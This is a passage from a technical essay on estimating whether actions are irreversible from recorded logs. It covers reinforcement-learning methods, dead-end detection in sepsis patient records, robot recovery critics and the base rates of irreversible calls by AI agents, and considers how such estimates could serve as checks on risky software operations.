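3. Train the network to recover that order. It encodes both observations with the same weights, joins the codes and outputs the probability that the observation in first place happened first.
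4. Choose a threshold $\beta$, and treat the step from $x$ to $x'$ as irreversible if $\psi(x,x') > \beta$. A threshold close to 1 selects steps that almost nobody reverses, while one just above 0.5 also selects steps that are merely hard to reverse.

This method scores a step after it has happened. To estimate the score beforehand, Grinsztajn and colleagues train another network to predict it from only the state and the proposed action. The loss printed in their appendix has the states in the wrong order for this purpose, so anyone who copies it should check the sign. They use the estimates in two ways. Reversibility-aware exploration subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward after a hard-to-reverse step, and reversibility-aware control rejects any action that scores below a threshold and draws another.

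### What a low score proves

Theorem 2 of the 2021 paper connects the score to the real degree of reversibility under the logged policy:

$$\bar\varphi_\pi(s,a) \ge \frac{\varphi_\pi(s,a)}{2}$$

The factor of two is needed because a perfectly reversible step scores only 0.5. If a process moves back and forth between two states forever, as the rubber ball does, each state comes first in half the pairs. Suppose that 1,000 sampled pairs each contain one state with the table and one without it, and that the table is present in the later state in 30 of them. The empirical reversibility is 3%, so under the policy that produced the log, the probability of getting the table back is at most 6%, ignoring sampling error.

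The proof gives a tighter bound when the action always leads to the same state. If $\alpha$ is the probability of returning, the score is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, so a score of 3% means $\alpha$ is at most about 3.1%. The looser bound is still needed when the action can lead to several states. If 6% of deletions lead to a state from which the table always comes back, and the rest lead to a state from which it never does, the true probability of returning is 6%. The tighter bound, applied to each state, allows an average score as low as 3% in this case.

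Under both bounds, a low score implies a low chance of return, but a high score does not imply a high chance. For example, a log might record only whether a table exists. The table is absent for 100 steps, present for the next 100, and absent for another 100 after someone drops it. The table is present first in 10,000 pairs and second in another 10,000, so dropping it scores 0.5, the same as the rubber ball, even though nobody ever restored it. The table's creation looked like a return because the state description left out the table's contents.

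The theorem also assumes that pairs can be any distance apart. If every restoration takes longer than the window $w$, the sampled pairs will contain no returns even when the true probability of return is 1.

For an agent choosing what to do, the question is usually whether *anyone* could undo the action, which is $\varphi$ without the subscript. Proposition 1 addresses this on the condition that the logged policy takes every action in every state with a probability above some $\rho$:

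$$\bar\varphi_\pi(s,a) \ge \frac{\rho^K}{2}\,\varphi_K(s,a)$$

The factor $\rho^K$ is a lower limit on the chance that the policy follows the best $K$-step recovery by accident. If the policy takes each action at least 1% of the time and the undo needs three steps, the right-hand side for an undo that always works is $0.01^3/2$. Returns must be rarer than one in two million for the log to rule out such an undo. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about six million independent pairs with no returns among them, and pairs from the same run are not independent. If an agent picks at random among 500 tools one time in ten, $\rho$ is 0.0002 and the threshold falls to one in 250 billion.

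### Experiments on recorded trajectories

Most of the evidence relevant to logs comes from three experiments in which Grinsztajn and colleagues trained the precedence network offline on 100,000 trajectories from an agent that acted at random.

In Cartpole, a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. The researchers raised the episode limit from 200 steps to 50,000. They trained the network on 3 million pairs from random trajectories, which lasted 20 steps on average before the pole fell. They then took an agent that still acted at random and rejected any action that scored below a threshold. Ferret reports that with the threshold at 0.4, this agent kept the pole up for all 50,000 steps. Two standard learning algorithms, DQN and M-DQN, reached at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps respectively after 2 million steps of training. So a record made up almost entirely of short failures was enough for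 near-perfect control, at least in an environment with two actions and a state of four numbers.

The next world, Turf, is a 10 by 10 grid in which grass turns brown for good when the agent steps on it, while a stone path stays as it is. An agent with a filter set at 0.2 reached the goal without spoiling any grass throughout training, although it learned more slowly than an agent without one. Above 0.4, the filter rejected so many actions that the agent never reached the goal.

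Sokoban is a puzzle in which a warehouse keeper pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. Only about 1% of actions are irreversible, according to Ferret, but roughly half the levels can't be solved without one, for instance because a target lies against a wall. The agent therefore received a penalty for irreversible steps but was still allowed to take them. It learned to solve all 1,000 levels consistently and did better than the same agent without the penalty.

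Sokoban also contains a reversal that takes at least 17 moves, because the keeper has to walk around a box and push it back from other sides. Even with only four equally likely moves, Proposition 1 would guarantee returns in just one pair in 34 billion, and the network trained on 20 million pairs. Grinsztajn and colleagues still found its estimates highly accurate. The theory cannot explain this, so the network presumably generalised from easier reversals in similar positions. An estimator for software operations would also have to generalise from similar cases, because few incidents are exactly alike.

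The threshold must be chosen carefully when outcomes depend partly on chance. In another test, an agent that chose its actions at random walked near a cliff while wind sometimes pushed it towards the edge. It earned one point for each step it survived, up to 250.

| Threshold of the filter | Score without wind | Score with a 10% chance of a push | Score with a 20% chance | Score with a 40% chance |
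|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 59.1 | 29.2 | 18.7 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 250.0 | 56.0 | 26.7 | 12.5 |
| 0.2 | 250.0 | 56.3 | 29.2 | 24.9 |
| 0.3 | 250.0 | 80.2 | 85.8 | 152.2 |
| 0.4 | 250.0 | 248.5 | 238.6 | 250.0 |

Any threshold works without wind, but when wind pushes one time in ten, a threshold of 0.2 gives less than a quarter of the possible score. Turf became unsolvable at thresholds above 0.4, so no threshold is safe to carry over from one system to another without testing.

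All these worlds suit the method because the agent sees the entire state, and the moves that reverse a step are ordinary ones that a random agent tries constantly. The agent also keeps dropping the pole and trampling the grass, which is harmless in a simulation. In a company's database, random actions could do real damage, so the records would have to come from people doing their jobs.

### The follow-up with an undo button

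Sorstkins and colleagues criticise precedence on four points. The classifier can learn the quirks of one policy, a fixed window misses slow returns, a single threshold is used for every state, and an agent that has taken a damaging step cannot undo it. Their alternative needs no network. After each action, the program checks whether the earlier state recurs within $K$ steps. The running average of these results, $\Phi(s,a)$, directly estimates the chance of such a return under the agent's own policy. They also add a penalty for low $\Phi$ and a rollback that returns the agent to its previous state when a step turns out about three times as badly as expected.

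They tested the parts separately over 100,000 episodes in two small simulated worlds. In CliffWalking an agent has to cross a grid beside a cliff, and in Taxi it has to pick up a passenger and drop them off at the right place.

| Agent | CliffWalking, mean reward | Falls per episode | Taxi, mean reward | Illegal actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | −399.8 | 2.209 | −1,652.9 | 110.2 |
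| With the reversibility penalty only | −427.5 | 2.378 | −1,686.1 | 111.8 |
| With rollback only | −174.9 | 0.004 | −551.8 | 0.033 |
| With everything | −179.8 | 0.004 | −567.1 | 0.069 |

All of the gain came from rollback. The learned estimate of reversibility made both agents perform slightly worse than ordinary Q-learning when used alone, and adding it to rollback did not help. In Taxi, the complete agent rolled back 111.5 times per episode, almost exactly as often as the ordinary agent took illegal actions. This suggests that the complete agent kept attempting illegal actions and undoing them.

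This is weaker evidence against learning from time order than it looks. A fall in CliffWalking loses the agent 100 points and returns it to the start, but the agent can then walk back to any cell it has visited. The fall is harmful but reversible, so an accurate estimator of irreversibility should not flag it. The experiment does show how much an available undo helps compared with a prediction. Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that rollback requires a way to restore the previous state, which a real system may not have.

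### Trying the method on a production log

A reversible step can look irreversible in operational logs simply because people rarely reverse it. Engineers often add an index to a database table to speed up searches and seldom remove it, although one command would do so. The logs therefore repeatedly show the table without the index first and the table with it later. Grinsztajn and colleagues themselves warn that if an agent always visits one state before another, the classifier will probably learn that order whether or not it is easy to go back.

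Most deletions are also deliberate, so nobody tries to reverse them. Suppose people drop 10,000 temporary tables in a year, want 20 of them back, and recover all 20. Precedence estimation would correctly find that the probability of return under the logged policy is tiny (0.2%), even though every attempt at restoration succeeded. A score computed from this log mostly measures how often people want deleted tables back.

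Somebody also has to choose which fields make up the state, and that choice largely determines which actions look irreversible. In Turf a cell is green or brown, but the complete state of a busy database never recurs, because customers add rows while engineers are restoring the lost ones. Every action therefore looks irreversible if complete states are compared. Checking something coarser, such as whether the table exists, repeats the mistake of counting the table's creation as a restoration.

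The time window can also be too short to include both a deletion and its reversal. AWS needed about 24 hours to restore Grigorev's course database. In a log with one event per second, a window that includes both the deletion and the restoration would have to span about 86,400 events. The three offline experiments used windows of 15, 120 and 200 steps.

If an observation contains a timestamp, the network can order every pair perfectly from that alone, and all steps score as irreversible. In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) saw a mild form of this problem in a forerunner of the method. They trained a function of the state to rise over time along recorded runs. In a small world with vases, the function stayed level while a random agent walked around, and it jumped when the agent broke a vase. After they added a clock to the state, the function also rose steadily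 with the clock, though most of the jumps remained visible. Timestamps are easy to delete from a log before training, but an engineer may not think to remove request numbers, software versions and total disk usage, which also grow over time.

Researchers can check which fields the network relies on. Yang, Xie and Zisserman (2024), in *Made to Order*, trained a network to sort shuffled images and mark the regions it used. Only changes that go steadily in one direction help with sorting, so the network marked new buildings in satellite images but not seasonal water levels, and it marked the hour hand in pictures of a clock. The same kind of check on log fields would show if a network was relying on a counter. But the method marks new buildings and clock hands alike, so a person who knows the system still has to say which marked changes are losses.

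Logs from emergency work have the opposite fault. Rahaman and colleagues mention kintsugi, the Japanese craft of mending broken pottery. In records of a mender's work, broken bowls come first and whole ones later, so breaking a bowl looks like going back in time. A log that starts when an on-call engineer opens an incident follows the same order. A model trained only on such logs would learn that broken systems become working ones, and would rate breaking a working system as safe.

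Rahaman and colleagues avoid this by collecting data with a random policy, whose actions are too haphazard to repair anything. Grinsztajn and colleagues set a somewhat weaker requirement. Their agents should be learning, so that the policy changes over time, and should have an incentive not to act too predictably. The researchers provide this incentive by rewarding randomness in the choice of actions. Together, these two conditions reduce the risk that the network learns one agent's habits.

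A production log meets this condition only in part. It covers many engineers and programs, and their habits change as staff and software change. For the actions that matter most, however, companies work to remove variety. Scripts run the same commands in the same order, people follow written procedures, and permissions prevent most users from restoring anything. If the logged policy never takes an action needed for an undo, $\rho$ is zero and so is the bound in Proposition 1, and an undo can't be ruled out however many times the log shows no return. The PocketOS deletion was such a case, because the host's restoration would not appear among the actions in PocketOS's own log.

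A company could create the variety in a disposable copy of its system, where an agent can drop and restore tables at random. This would meet the theorems' conditions far better than the production log does, but the copy has no customers who might read a leaked file and no host with its own backups. The valuable part of the production log is its record of returns to an earlier state. One verified restoration proves that somebody could undo the action in that situation, even if the log also contains many deletions that were never reversed.

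### Joining pieces of a return from different logs

Often no single log contains the complete way back, although several logs contain parts of it. Since 2025 a number of methods for learning from recorded trajectories have addressed this. They estimate how many steps it takes to get from one state to another, with a distance $d$ that may be short in one direction and long in the other and that obeys the triangle inequality:

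$$d(s',s) \le d(s',m) + d(m,s)$$

Suppose one log shows an engineer recreating a dropped table, without its data, in two steps, and another shows a colleague filling an empty table from a saved file in three. Neither log contains a full restoration, but together they imply one in at most five steps. This holds only if the middle state $m$, the empty table, is the same in both logs. If the description of the state leaves out whether a saved file exists, the calculation will produce this restoration even when the first engineer has no file to restore from.

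*Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) builds the inequality into the network, so that the method can combine recorded behaviours and handle chance. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar distance to simulated tasks of up to 4,000 steps, and to a real robot arm using unlabelled recordings of earlier work. Those horizons are closer to what a slow restoration needs than a window of 15.

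These methods are designed to reach goals, and using them to estimate irreversibility would be new. A large estimated distance from the new state back to the old one could mean that there is no way back or that nobody recorded one. The methods may also err towards underestimating distances, which is the more dangerous mistake in a program that approves deletions. *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* (2026) penalises overestimates more than underestimates, which favours the shortest routes that the data support and agrees with the definition of $\varphi$ as the best that any policy can do. In *TRASS*, Nair, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2018) went further and assumed reversibility from the start. They taught a robot to assemble blocks by pushing finished assemblies apart at random and playing the recordings backwards, and they exclude tasks such as cracking an egg.

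None of these works used logs from a production computer system. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs, they applied classes they had declared beforehand and learned nothing from the order of events. The nearest test of whether a learned estimator carries over to new tasks is in robotics. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) examines whether vision models can recognise from camera images that a robot has reached a state it cannot recover from. When a general vision-language model was asked directly, its answers had almost no predictive value. A simple linear classifier on the internal features of a pretrained vision model was highly accurate, but it failed on families of tasks with a different structure, because failures look different in those tasks. A model that has learned from database logs which deletions people reverse would probably need new data before anyone relied on it for cloud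 storage or email.

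## Learning from records that end in failure

The order of events in a log does not show whether a change was impossible to reverse or people simply didn't want to reverse it. Some logs also end with an outcome that matters to everyone and is always recorded. In intensive care, a well-studied case, hospitals record each patient's condition and treatment hour by hour until the patient recovers or dies. Nobody can experiment on these patients, or on a production database, to find the point of no return.

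Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, used such records to estimate when a patient was nearly beyond help. Their method is probably the closest to an irreversibility estimator among those that use records from real work.

### Dead-ends and the security condition

A dead-end is a state from which every possible sequence of actions leads to a bad final outcome. A patient in a medical dead-end will die whatever treatments are given, though perhaps not for many hours. The counterpart is a rescue state, from which the patient is certain to recover if the doctors choose correctly at every step. A wrong treatment can take the patient out of a rescue state.

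The definition of a dead-end resembles the degree of reversibility $\varphi$, because both depend on the best result that any way of acting could achieve. But $\varphi$ concerns returning to the earlier state, while a dead-end is a state from which no good ending is possible. An amputation, for example, is irreversible, but it does not lead to a dead-end if the patient recovers.

Fatemi and colleagues do not look for the best treatment, since that would require knowing how all the alternatives turn out. They limit the use of dangerous ones, through what they call the security condition:

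$$P_D(s,a) + F_D(s,a) \ge \lambda \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(s,a) \le 1-\lambda$$

$P_D(s,a)$ is the probability that treatment $a$ in state $s$ leads to a dead-end, $F_D(s,a)$ is the probability that the patient dies immediately, and $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy chooses the treatment. If a treatment leads to a dead-end or immediate death 80% of the time, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time.

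This only sets an upper limit, so a policy can satisfy it and still choose that treatment one time in five when a harmless alternative exists. Inside a dead-end, the limit is zero for every treatment, including doing nothing, so no policy can satisfy it.

### Two value functions

Nobody marks dead-ends in a hospital record, so $P_D$ has to come from somewhere else. In reinforcement learning, a value function $Q(s,a)$ gives the total reward to expect after action $a$ in state $s$, if the best possible choices follow. Fatemi and colleagues use two of them:

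- $Q_D$ measures the risk of a bad ending. The reward is −1 when the patient dies and 0 at every other step.
- $Q_R$ measures the chance of recovery. The reward is +1 when the patient recovers and 0 at every other step.

The discount factor, which usually makes later rewards count for less, is 1 in both. A death in three days therefore counts as much as a death in an hour. Both functions follow the same update rule:

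$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

$T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the treatment leads to state $s'$, $r$ is the reward for that step, and $Q$ is zero once the patient has recovered or died.

Suppose a patient is ill, failing, recovered or dead. On a low dose of a drug, an ill patient recovers with probability 0.6, stays ill with probability 0.3 and starts failing with probability 0.1. On a high dose, an ill patient recovers with probability 0.7 and starts failing with probability 0.3. A failing patient dies in the next period with probability 0.7 and otherwise keeps failing, whatever the dose. All values start at zero, and each round applies the rule once to every pair of state and dose.

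| Round | $Q_D$, failing, either dose | $Q_D$, ill, low dose | $Q_D$, ill, high dose | $Q_R$, ill, low dose | $Q_R$, ill, high dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 2 | −0.91 | −0.07 | −0.21 | 0.81 | 0.7 |
| 3 | −0.973 | −0.112 | −0.273 | 0.843 | 0.7 |
| Limit | −1 | −0.143 | −0.3 | 0.857 | 0.7 |

In round 2, for example, the low dose's value is $0.1 \times (-0.7) + 0.3 \times 0 = -0.07$. That value converges to the solution of $x = 0.1 \times (-1) + 0.3x$, which is $-1/7$, so one ill patient in seven dies even with the best care. The failing state's value reaches −1, which identifies it as a dead-end even though only deaths were penalized. A discount factor of 0.9 would have made that value −0.96, as if about 4% of failing patients could survive.

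After one round, the high dose has the better $Q_R$ because the calculation does not yet include the patients who stay ill on the low dose and recover later.

Fatemi and colleagues prove that the link between value and risk holds in general. The next state must be death, a dead-end, recovery, or some other state from which the patient may still die despite the best care. If $M_D$ is the probability of that last course of events, then for every state and treatment

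$$-Q_D = F_D + P_D + M_D$$

So $-Q_D$ is the lowest achievable probability of death after the treatment. Since $M_D$ cannot be negative, any policy with $\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$ meets the security condition for every $\lambda$. In the example, this limits the probability of choosing the low dose to 86% and the high dose to 70%.

In the limit, $Q_R$ equals $1 + Q_D$, because every patient in the example eventually recovers or dies. $Q_R$ therefore adds no information when the values are exact. Fatemi and colleagues estimate it anyway as a check on errors in $Q_D$, and raise a flag only when both estimates are low.

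Nobody knows $T$ for real records, so the researchers adjust a neural network after each recorded step to move its output towards the observed reward plus the best estimated value of the next state. That best value may belong to a treatment that doctors rarely gave to such patients, in which case the estimate is a guess.

### The sepsis study

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Fatemi and colleagues used the records of 19,611 adults with sepsis, of whom 1,881 (9.6%) died. The records came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital for 2001 to 2012. Each patient's record covered up to 72 hours in four-hour steps, with 44 variables. The treatments were the 25 combinations of five levels of intravenous fluid and five levels of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

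One network compressed the history of measurements and the latest treatment into 64 numbers, which two small networks used to estimate $Q_D$ and $Q_R$. Because deaths were rare, each training batch combined 62 ordinary steps with two final steps from patients who had died. The researchers trained on 75% of the patients, validated on 5% and reported results for the other 20%, which included 2,660 patients who survived and 282 who died.

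A treatment got a red flag if its $Q_D$ was below −0.25 and its $Q_R$ was below 0.75. A patient's state got a red flag if the median $Q_D$ and median $Q_R$ over all 25 treatments were below the same thresholds.

| Hours before the end of the record | State flagged red, survivors | State flagged red, non-survivors | Treatment flagged red, survivors | Treatment flagged red, non-survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
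| 72 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 48 | 0.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 24 | 0.1% | 10.6% | 0.6% | 12.2% |
| 12 | 0.2% | 14.7% | 0.4% | 12.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 17.8% | 0.6% | 13.4% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 20.1% |

Red flags were rare among survivors and became more common among non-survivors as death approached, but four hours before death, 78% of non-survivors were still in a state without a red flag. A looser yellow flag, with thresholds of −0.15 and 0.85, covered another 18%. The 2.7% at 48 hours is at most seven people.

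The low rates for survivors are partly due to timing. The hours are counted back from the end of the record, when survivors have recovered and are leaving intensive care, so few alarms would be expected. A doctor on the ward doesn't know how many hours remain. How long flags last is a fairer test because it covers the whole stay: 0.5% of survivors had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 32.6% of non-survivors. Fatemi and colleagues chose the thresholds from histograms of the test patients' values, so the error rates would probably be somewhat worse for new patients.

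The criterion for a red flag is also much weaker than the one for a dead-end. By definition, a dead-end has a $Q_D$ of −1 for every treatment, but a red flag requires only a median of −0.25. Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading the flags as exact dead-ends, and say that nobody should use them alone to deny a patient treatment.

They nonetheless describe more than 12% of the treatments given to non-survivors a day before death as detrimental. The flag doesn't establish that a treatment did harm, because it depends on the risk after the treatment, which may be above 25% for a very sick patient whatever the doctors give. The treatments given also had clearly worse estimated values than the best five of the 25 treatments, which is better evidence. But those five estimates may be guesses about treatments that few such patients received.

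### Modelling the whole range of outcomes

A value function is an average, and averages can hide a small chance of disaster. Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore estimated the entire distribution of the return $Z_D$, whose mean is $Q_D$. They replaced the mean with the conditional value at risk, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$, which is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. This can never be better than the overall mean, so

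$$-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_D) \ge -Q_D \ge P_D + F_D$$

and a policy that respects the stricter ceiling $1 + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ still meets the security condition. They also added a conservative penalty during training, which lowers the values of treatments that the records do not support.

Killian and colleagues used records from 6,188 sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV, the successor database, of whom 836 (13.5%) died. The records had 42 variables in hourly steps. They report that the new method warned about ten hours earlier on average than the original. They also used the area under the ROC curve to compare how well the methods separated survivors from non-survivors. That area is roughly the probability that a random non-survivor gets a worse score than a random survivor, and guessing gives 0.5.

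| | Mean only | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Without the conservative penalty | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| With the conservative penalty | 0.769 | 0.791 |

The original method separated these patients rather poorly, with an area under the curve of 0.663. The new method raised the area to 0.791, a relative gain that corresponds to the abstract's "20%" improvement in detection. This doesn't mean that the new method found 20% more of the dying patients. Most of the gain came from adding the penalty, which alone raised the area to 0.769. Modelling the distribution as well added only 0.022.

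There is a mathematical reason to expect little from the distribution itself. With a reward of −1 for death, 0 otherwise and no discounting, the true return has only two possible values. The probability of death $p$ then determines the whole distribution, and

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_D) = -\min(1,\, p/\alpha)$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$, a 5% risk of death becomes −0.5, and every risk of 10% or more becomes −1. In the four-state example, both doses for the ill patient would score −1, although one is twice as dangerous. The better separation therefore presumably comes from how the networks train, since the mean already determines the exact distribution.

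Much of the earlier warning may likewise come from raising the alarm at a lower level of risk. In LifeGate, a small grid world with a dead-end zone, the distributional method raised its alarm an average of three steps earlier than the original. Its threshold was −0.5 with $\alpha = 0.1$, while the original's was −0.15. If all the estimates were exact, the distributional method would raise its alarm at 5% risk and the original at 15%. In the hospital data, the distributional method also flagged survivors earlier, by about as much as non-survivors.

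### When sicker patients get stronger treatment

A death in the data shows that one course of care failed, but another might have worked. It may not even show that the care was poor, because doctors give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients. Suppose 200 patients look the same in the records, but doctors at the bedside can see that half are severely ill and half moderately ill. They give a drug to 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the moderate ones.

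| | Moderately ill | Severely ill | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 8 of 80 die (10%) | 10 of 20 die (50%) | 18 of 100 die |
| With the drug | 1 of 20 die (5%) | 32 of 80 die (40%) | 33 of 100 die |

The drug lowers the death rate in both groups, but because of confounding by severity, a network trained only on the records would estimate a $Q_D$ of −0.33 with the drug and −0.18 without it. More records of the same kind would make these estimates more precise but would not correct the bias.

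Fatemi and colleagues answer by comparing patients before and after their first red or yellow flag. They selected everyone in the test group with at least 24 hours of data before the flag and 16 hours after it, which left 77 survivors and 74 non-survivors. Before the flag, the two groups had very similar estimated values and similar organ-failure scores. Afterwards, the survivors improved and the non-survivors deteriorated sharply. They write that this "rejects the argument that survivors and nonsurvivors are inherently different". They add that most non-survivors did not arrive in a hopeless condition, since 89.3% had no flag in their first eight hours.

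This makes the crudest version of the objection unlikely, but it does not remove the confounding. None of these patients had an earlier flag, so the selection itself makes their estimated values somewhat similar. Groups with similar average scores can also differ in ways the records don't capture. The doses of fluids and vasopressors rose sharply four to eight hours before the flag. Fatemi and colleagues take this as a sign that treatment may help push patients into dead-ends, but doses would also rise if doctors had noticed the decline first. Because the network's input includes the latest treatment, the flag may partly reflect the doctors' alarm. Slightly more than half of these patients survived, so a first flag is far from being a point of no return.

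Some of the deaths followed a decision to stop treatment. Fatemi and colleagues count a non-survivor's last recorded point as death, including when staff disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to end. All three case histories they give mention comfort care near the end. If doctors stop treating patients they believe are beyond help, nearly all of those patients die, and a network trained on the records will classify such patients as beyond help whether or not the doctors were right. Incident records have the same problem when an engineering team stops searching for a backup because it thinks none exists.

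Neither study is conclusive. Fatemi and colleagues had no data from a separate hospital, and clinicians did not review the flags. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about individual treatments, and their study is not an independent replication because two of its three authors also worked on the first.

*medR* (2026), a more recent paper on intensive care, supports the objection. It argues that robust patients may survive poor care while very sick patients die despite the best care, so learning from deaths alone can produce what it calls "superstitious learning". In its experiments, a policy trained only on survival or death had the lowest estimated return on both sepsis and mechanical ventilation. The paper's remedy is to reward signs that the patient is stabilising. The experiments concern the choice of treatment, so they don't directly test whether dead-end flags are accurate.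 The remedy still has an equivalent for databases, where an estimator can track the number of intact copies from hour to hour without waiting for a final loss.

Severity would bias a software estimator in much the same way. Engineers mostly ask the cloud host for emergency help after the ordinary restore has failed, so these requests would often precede permanent losses in the records. An estimator could therefore rate asking for help as dangerous, even though Grigorev got his course database back that way.

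### Failures that somebody staged

Causing failures on purpose removes confounding by severity, because the system's hidden condition then doesn't affect which action it gets. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) did this with robots in *Recovery RL*. In the navigation tasks, they steered the robot towards the nearest obstacle. In a task where a robot arm had to lift a red block without toppling the others, they added random noise to the arm's movements when it came close to the blocks. They trained a risk critic on the logged violations before the robot began to learn its task.

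The critic estimates the discounted probability that a violation will follow:

$$Q^\pi_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[Q^\pi_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if the state violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy takes over from the policy that is learning the task.

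This differs from $Q_D$ in two ways that matter for irreversibility. First, the expectation is over the robot's current policy $\pi$, not the best possible one, so a high value may mean only that the current policy is poor. Second, the critic discounts future violations. In one version of the block task, $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ was 0.75 and the threshold was 0.25. A violation certain to happen in four steps scores 0.32 and triggers the recovery policy, but one certain to happen in five scores 0.24 and does not. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that too high a $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ spread the estimated risk over so many states that safe and unsafe ones became hard to tell apart. The discount factor of 1 in the sepsis studies avoids the short horizon but does nothing to limit this spread.

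The logs were small. In the block task, 363 of 20,000 recorded steps contained a violation. Performance stayed good with only 1,000 steps, which would include about 18 violations at the same rate, but was much worse without any training on the logs. Across six simulated tasks, the method achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method, and about three times as many on a physical surgical robot.

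The method still failed in two ways. In the block task, the recovery policy was already in control for at least 95% of the remaining violations, so the critic had predicted the danger but the robot couldn't escape it. On the physical robot, the recovery policy wasn't in control for any of the violations, which means the estimated risk had stayed too low. A company testing an estimator should count these failures separately, because better predictions won't prevent the ones caused by the recovery procedure.

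### Asking where the way back ended

Researchers cannot deliberately cause failures in patients or production databases, but an expert can review a finished record and judge when recovery became impossible. A recorded death doesn't show when that happened, so the expert's judgment adds missing information, although it is an opinion rather than an observation.

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, reduce the number of questions with a binary search. They call a state reversible if the robot can still return from it to where its attempts begin. The first question is about the state in the middle of the recording. If that state is reversible, so is everything before it, and the search continues in the later half; otherwise everything after it is irreversible too, and the search continues in the earlier half. Each answer halves what remains, so 20 questions are enough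 for a log of a million lines.

| Simulated task | What the robot cannot undo alone | Labels requested | Labels for every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Falling into a trench | 3,260 | 200,000 |
| Tabletop | Dropping a mug outside the boundary | 1,021 | |
| Peg insertion | Dropping the peg off the table | 2,083 | |
| Running robot | Flipping onto its back | 8,748 | 3 million |

A classifier learns from these labels, and the robot asks for help when the classifier labels its state irreversible. Xie and colleagues needed 80 resets for the tabletop task and 124 for peg insertion, or about one every 25,000 steps. Grinsztajn and colleagues' label-free method, which learns from the order of events, needed considerably more. At least in these simulations, a few thousand expert labels reduced resets more than order alone did. In the maze, however, the classifier marked everything away from the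 correct path as irreversible, including places the robot could easily leave. This helped the robot stay on the path, but a tool that made the same mistake about database commands would block much harmless work.

The search is valid only if no irreversible state is followed by a reversible one. Xie and colleagues meet this condition by searching only between two resets. Company records often violate it because outsiders step in, as AWS did when it restored Grigorev's database. If the midpoint of the record falls after the restoration, it is labeled reversible, and the search gives the same label to the earlier hours without the database, although Grigorev could not have recovered the data alone. Whoever prepares the record therefore has to cut it wherever an outsider intervened. If an incident put several kinds of data at risk, as at GitLab, each kind needs its own search.

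Wrong answers also do more harm than in ordinary labelling, because one mistake at the midpoint can mislabel half the record. If an engineer is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all 20 answers are correct in only 36% of searches. Asking five engineers each question and taking the majority answer would raise this to about 98%, and would still require only 100 answers for a million lines.

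## How few irreversible cases there are

Twenty answers can locate the point of no return in a log, but only if the log contains an irreversible loss. How much ordinary work it takes to produce such a log depends on the base rate of these losses, which is the share of all actions, not only recorded failures, that result in one.

### A measured share of agent actions

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls at random from its customers' traffic for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Its model, Claude, read the instructions and conversation leading up to each call and judged 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, to be irreversible. The only example Anthropic gives is an email to a customer. Companies usually want such emails sent, so the rate of irreversible accidents must be much lower than 0.8%.

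With nearly a million calls, the sampling error is less than 0.02 percentage points. Classification errors could be far larger, because privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the calls, and Claude could know about a backup only if the conversation mentioned it. If Claude recognised 90% of the irreversible calls and wrongly classified 0.5% of the reversible ones as irreversible, the true share would be 0.34%, and most of the 8,000 would be mistakes. If Claude instead misclassified no reversible calls but missed half of the irreversible ones, the true share would be 1.6%, almost five times as high.

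The sample also counts calls, so an agent that edits files hundreds of times contributes far more than one that sends a single email. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and some probably came from tests in which nothing real happened. A company whose agents mostly write to customers should expect a much higher share of irreversible calls. Waghmare and Sufi's registry lists 21% of its tools as irreversible, which is compatible with 0.8% of calls being irreversible if agents use the other tools much more often.

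### What rarity does to an alarm

Take an estimator that flags 90% of irreversible calls (its sensitivity) and 5% of reversible ones (its false-alarm rate). In 100,000 calls with 800 irreversible ones, it raises 720 true alarms and 4,960 false ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 720 out of 5,680, or about 13%. With base rate $\pi$, sensitivity $s$ and false-alarm rate $f$,

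$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

Because $1-\pi$ is close to 1, precision depends mostly on how $f$ compares with $\pi$. The last column below is for a detector that should flag only irreversible mistakes, assuming 1% of irreversible calls are mistakes.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 100,000 calls | Precision, 800 irreversible calls | Precision, 8 irreversible mistakes |
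|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,960 | 13% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 992 | 42% | 0.7% |
| 0.4% | 397 | 64% | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 88% | 6.7% |

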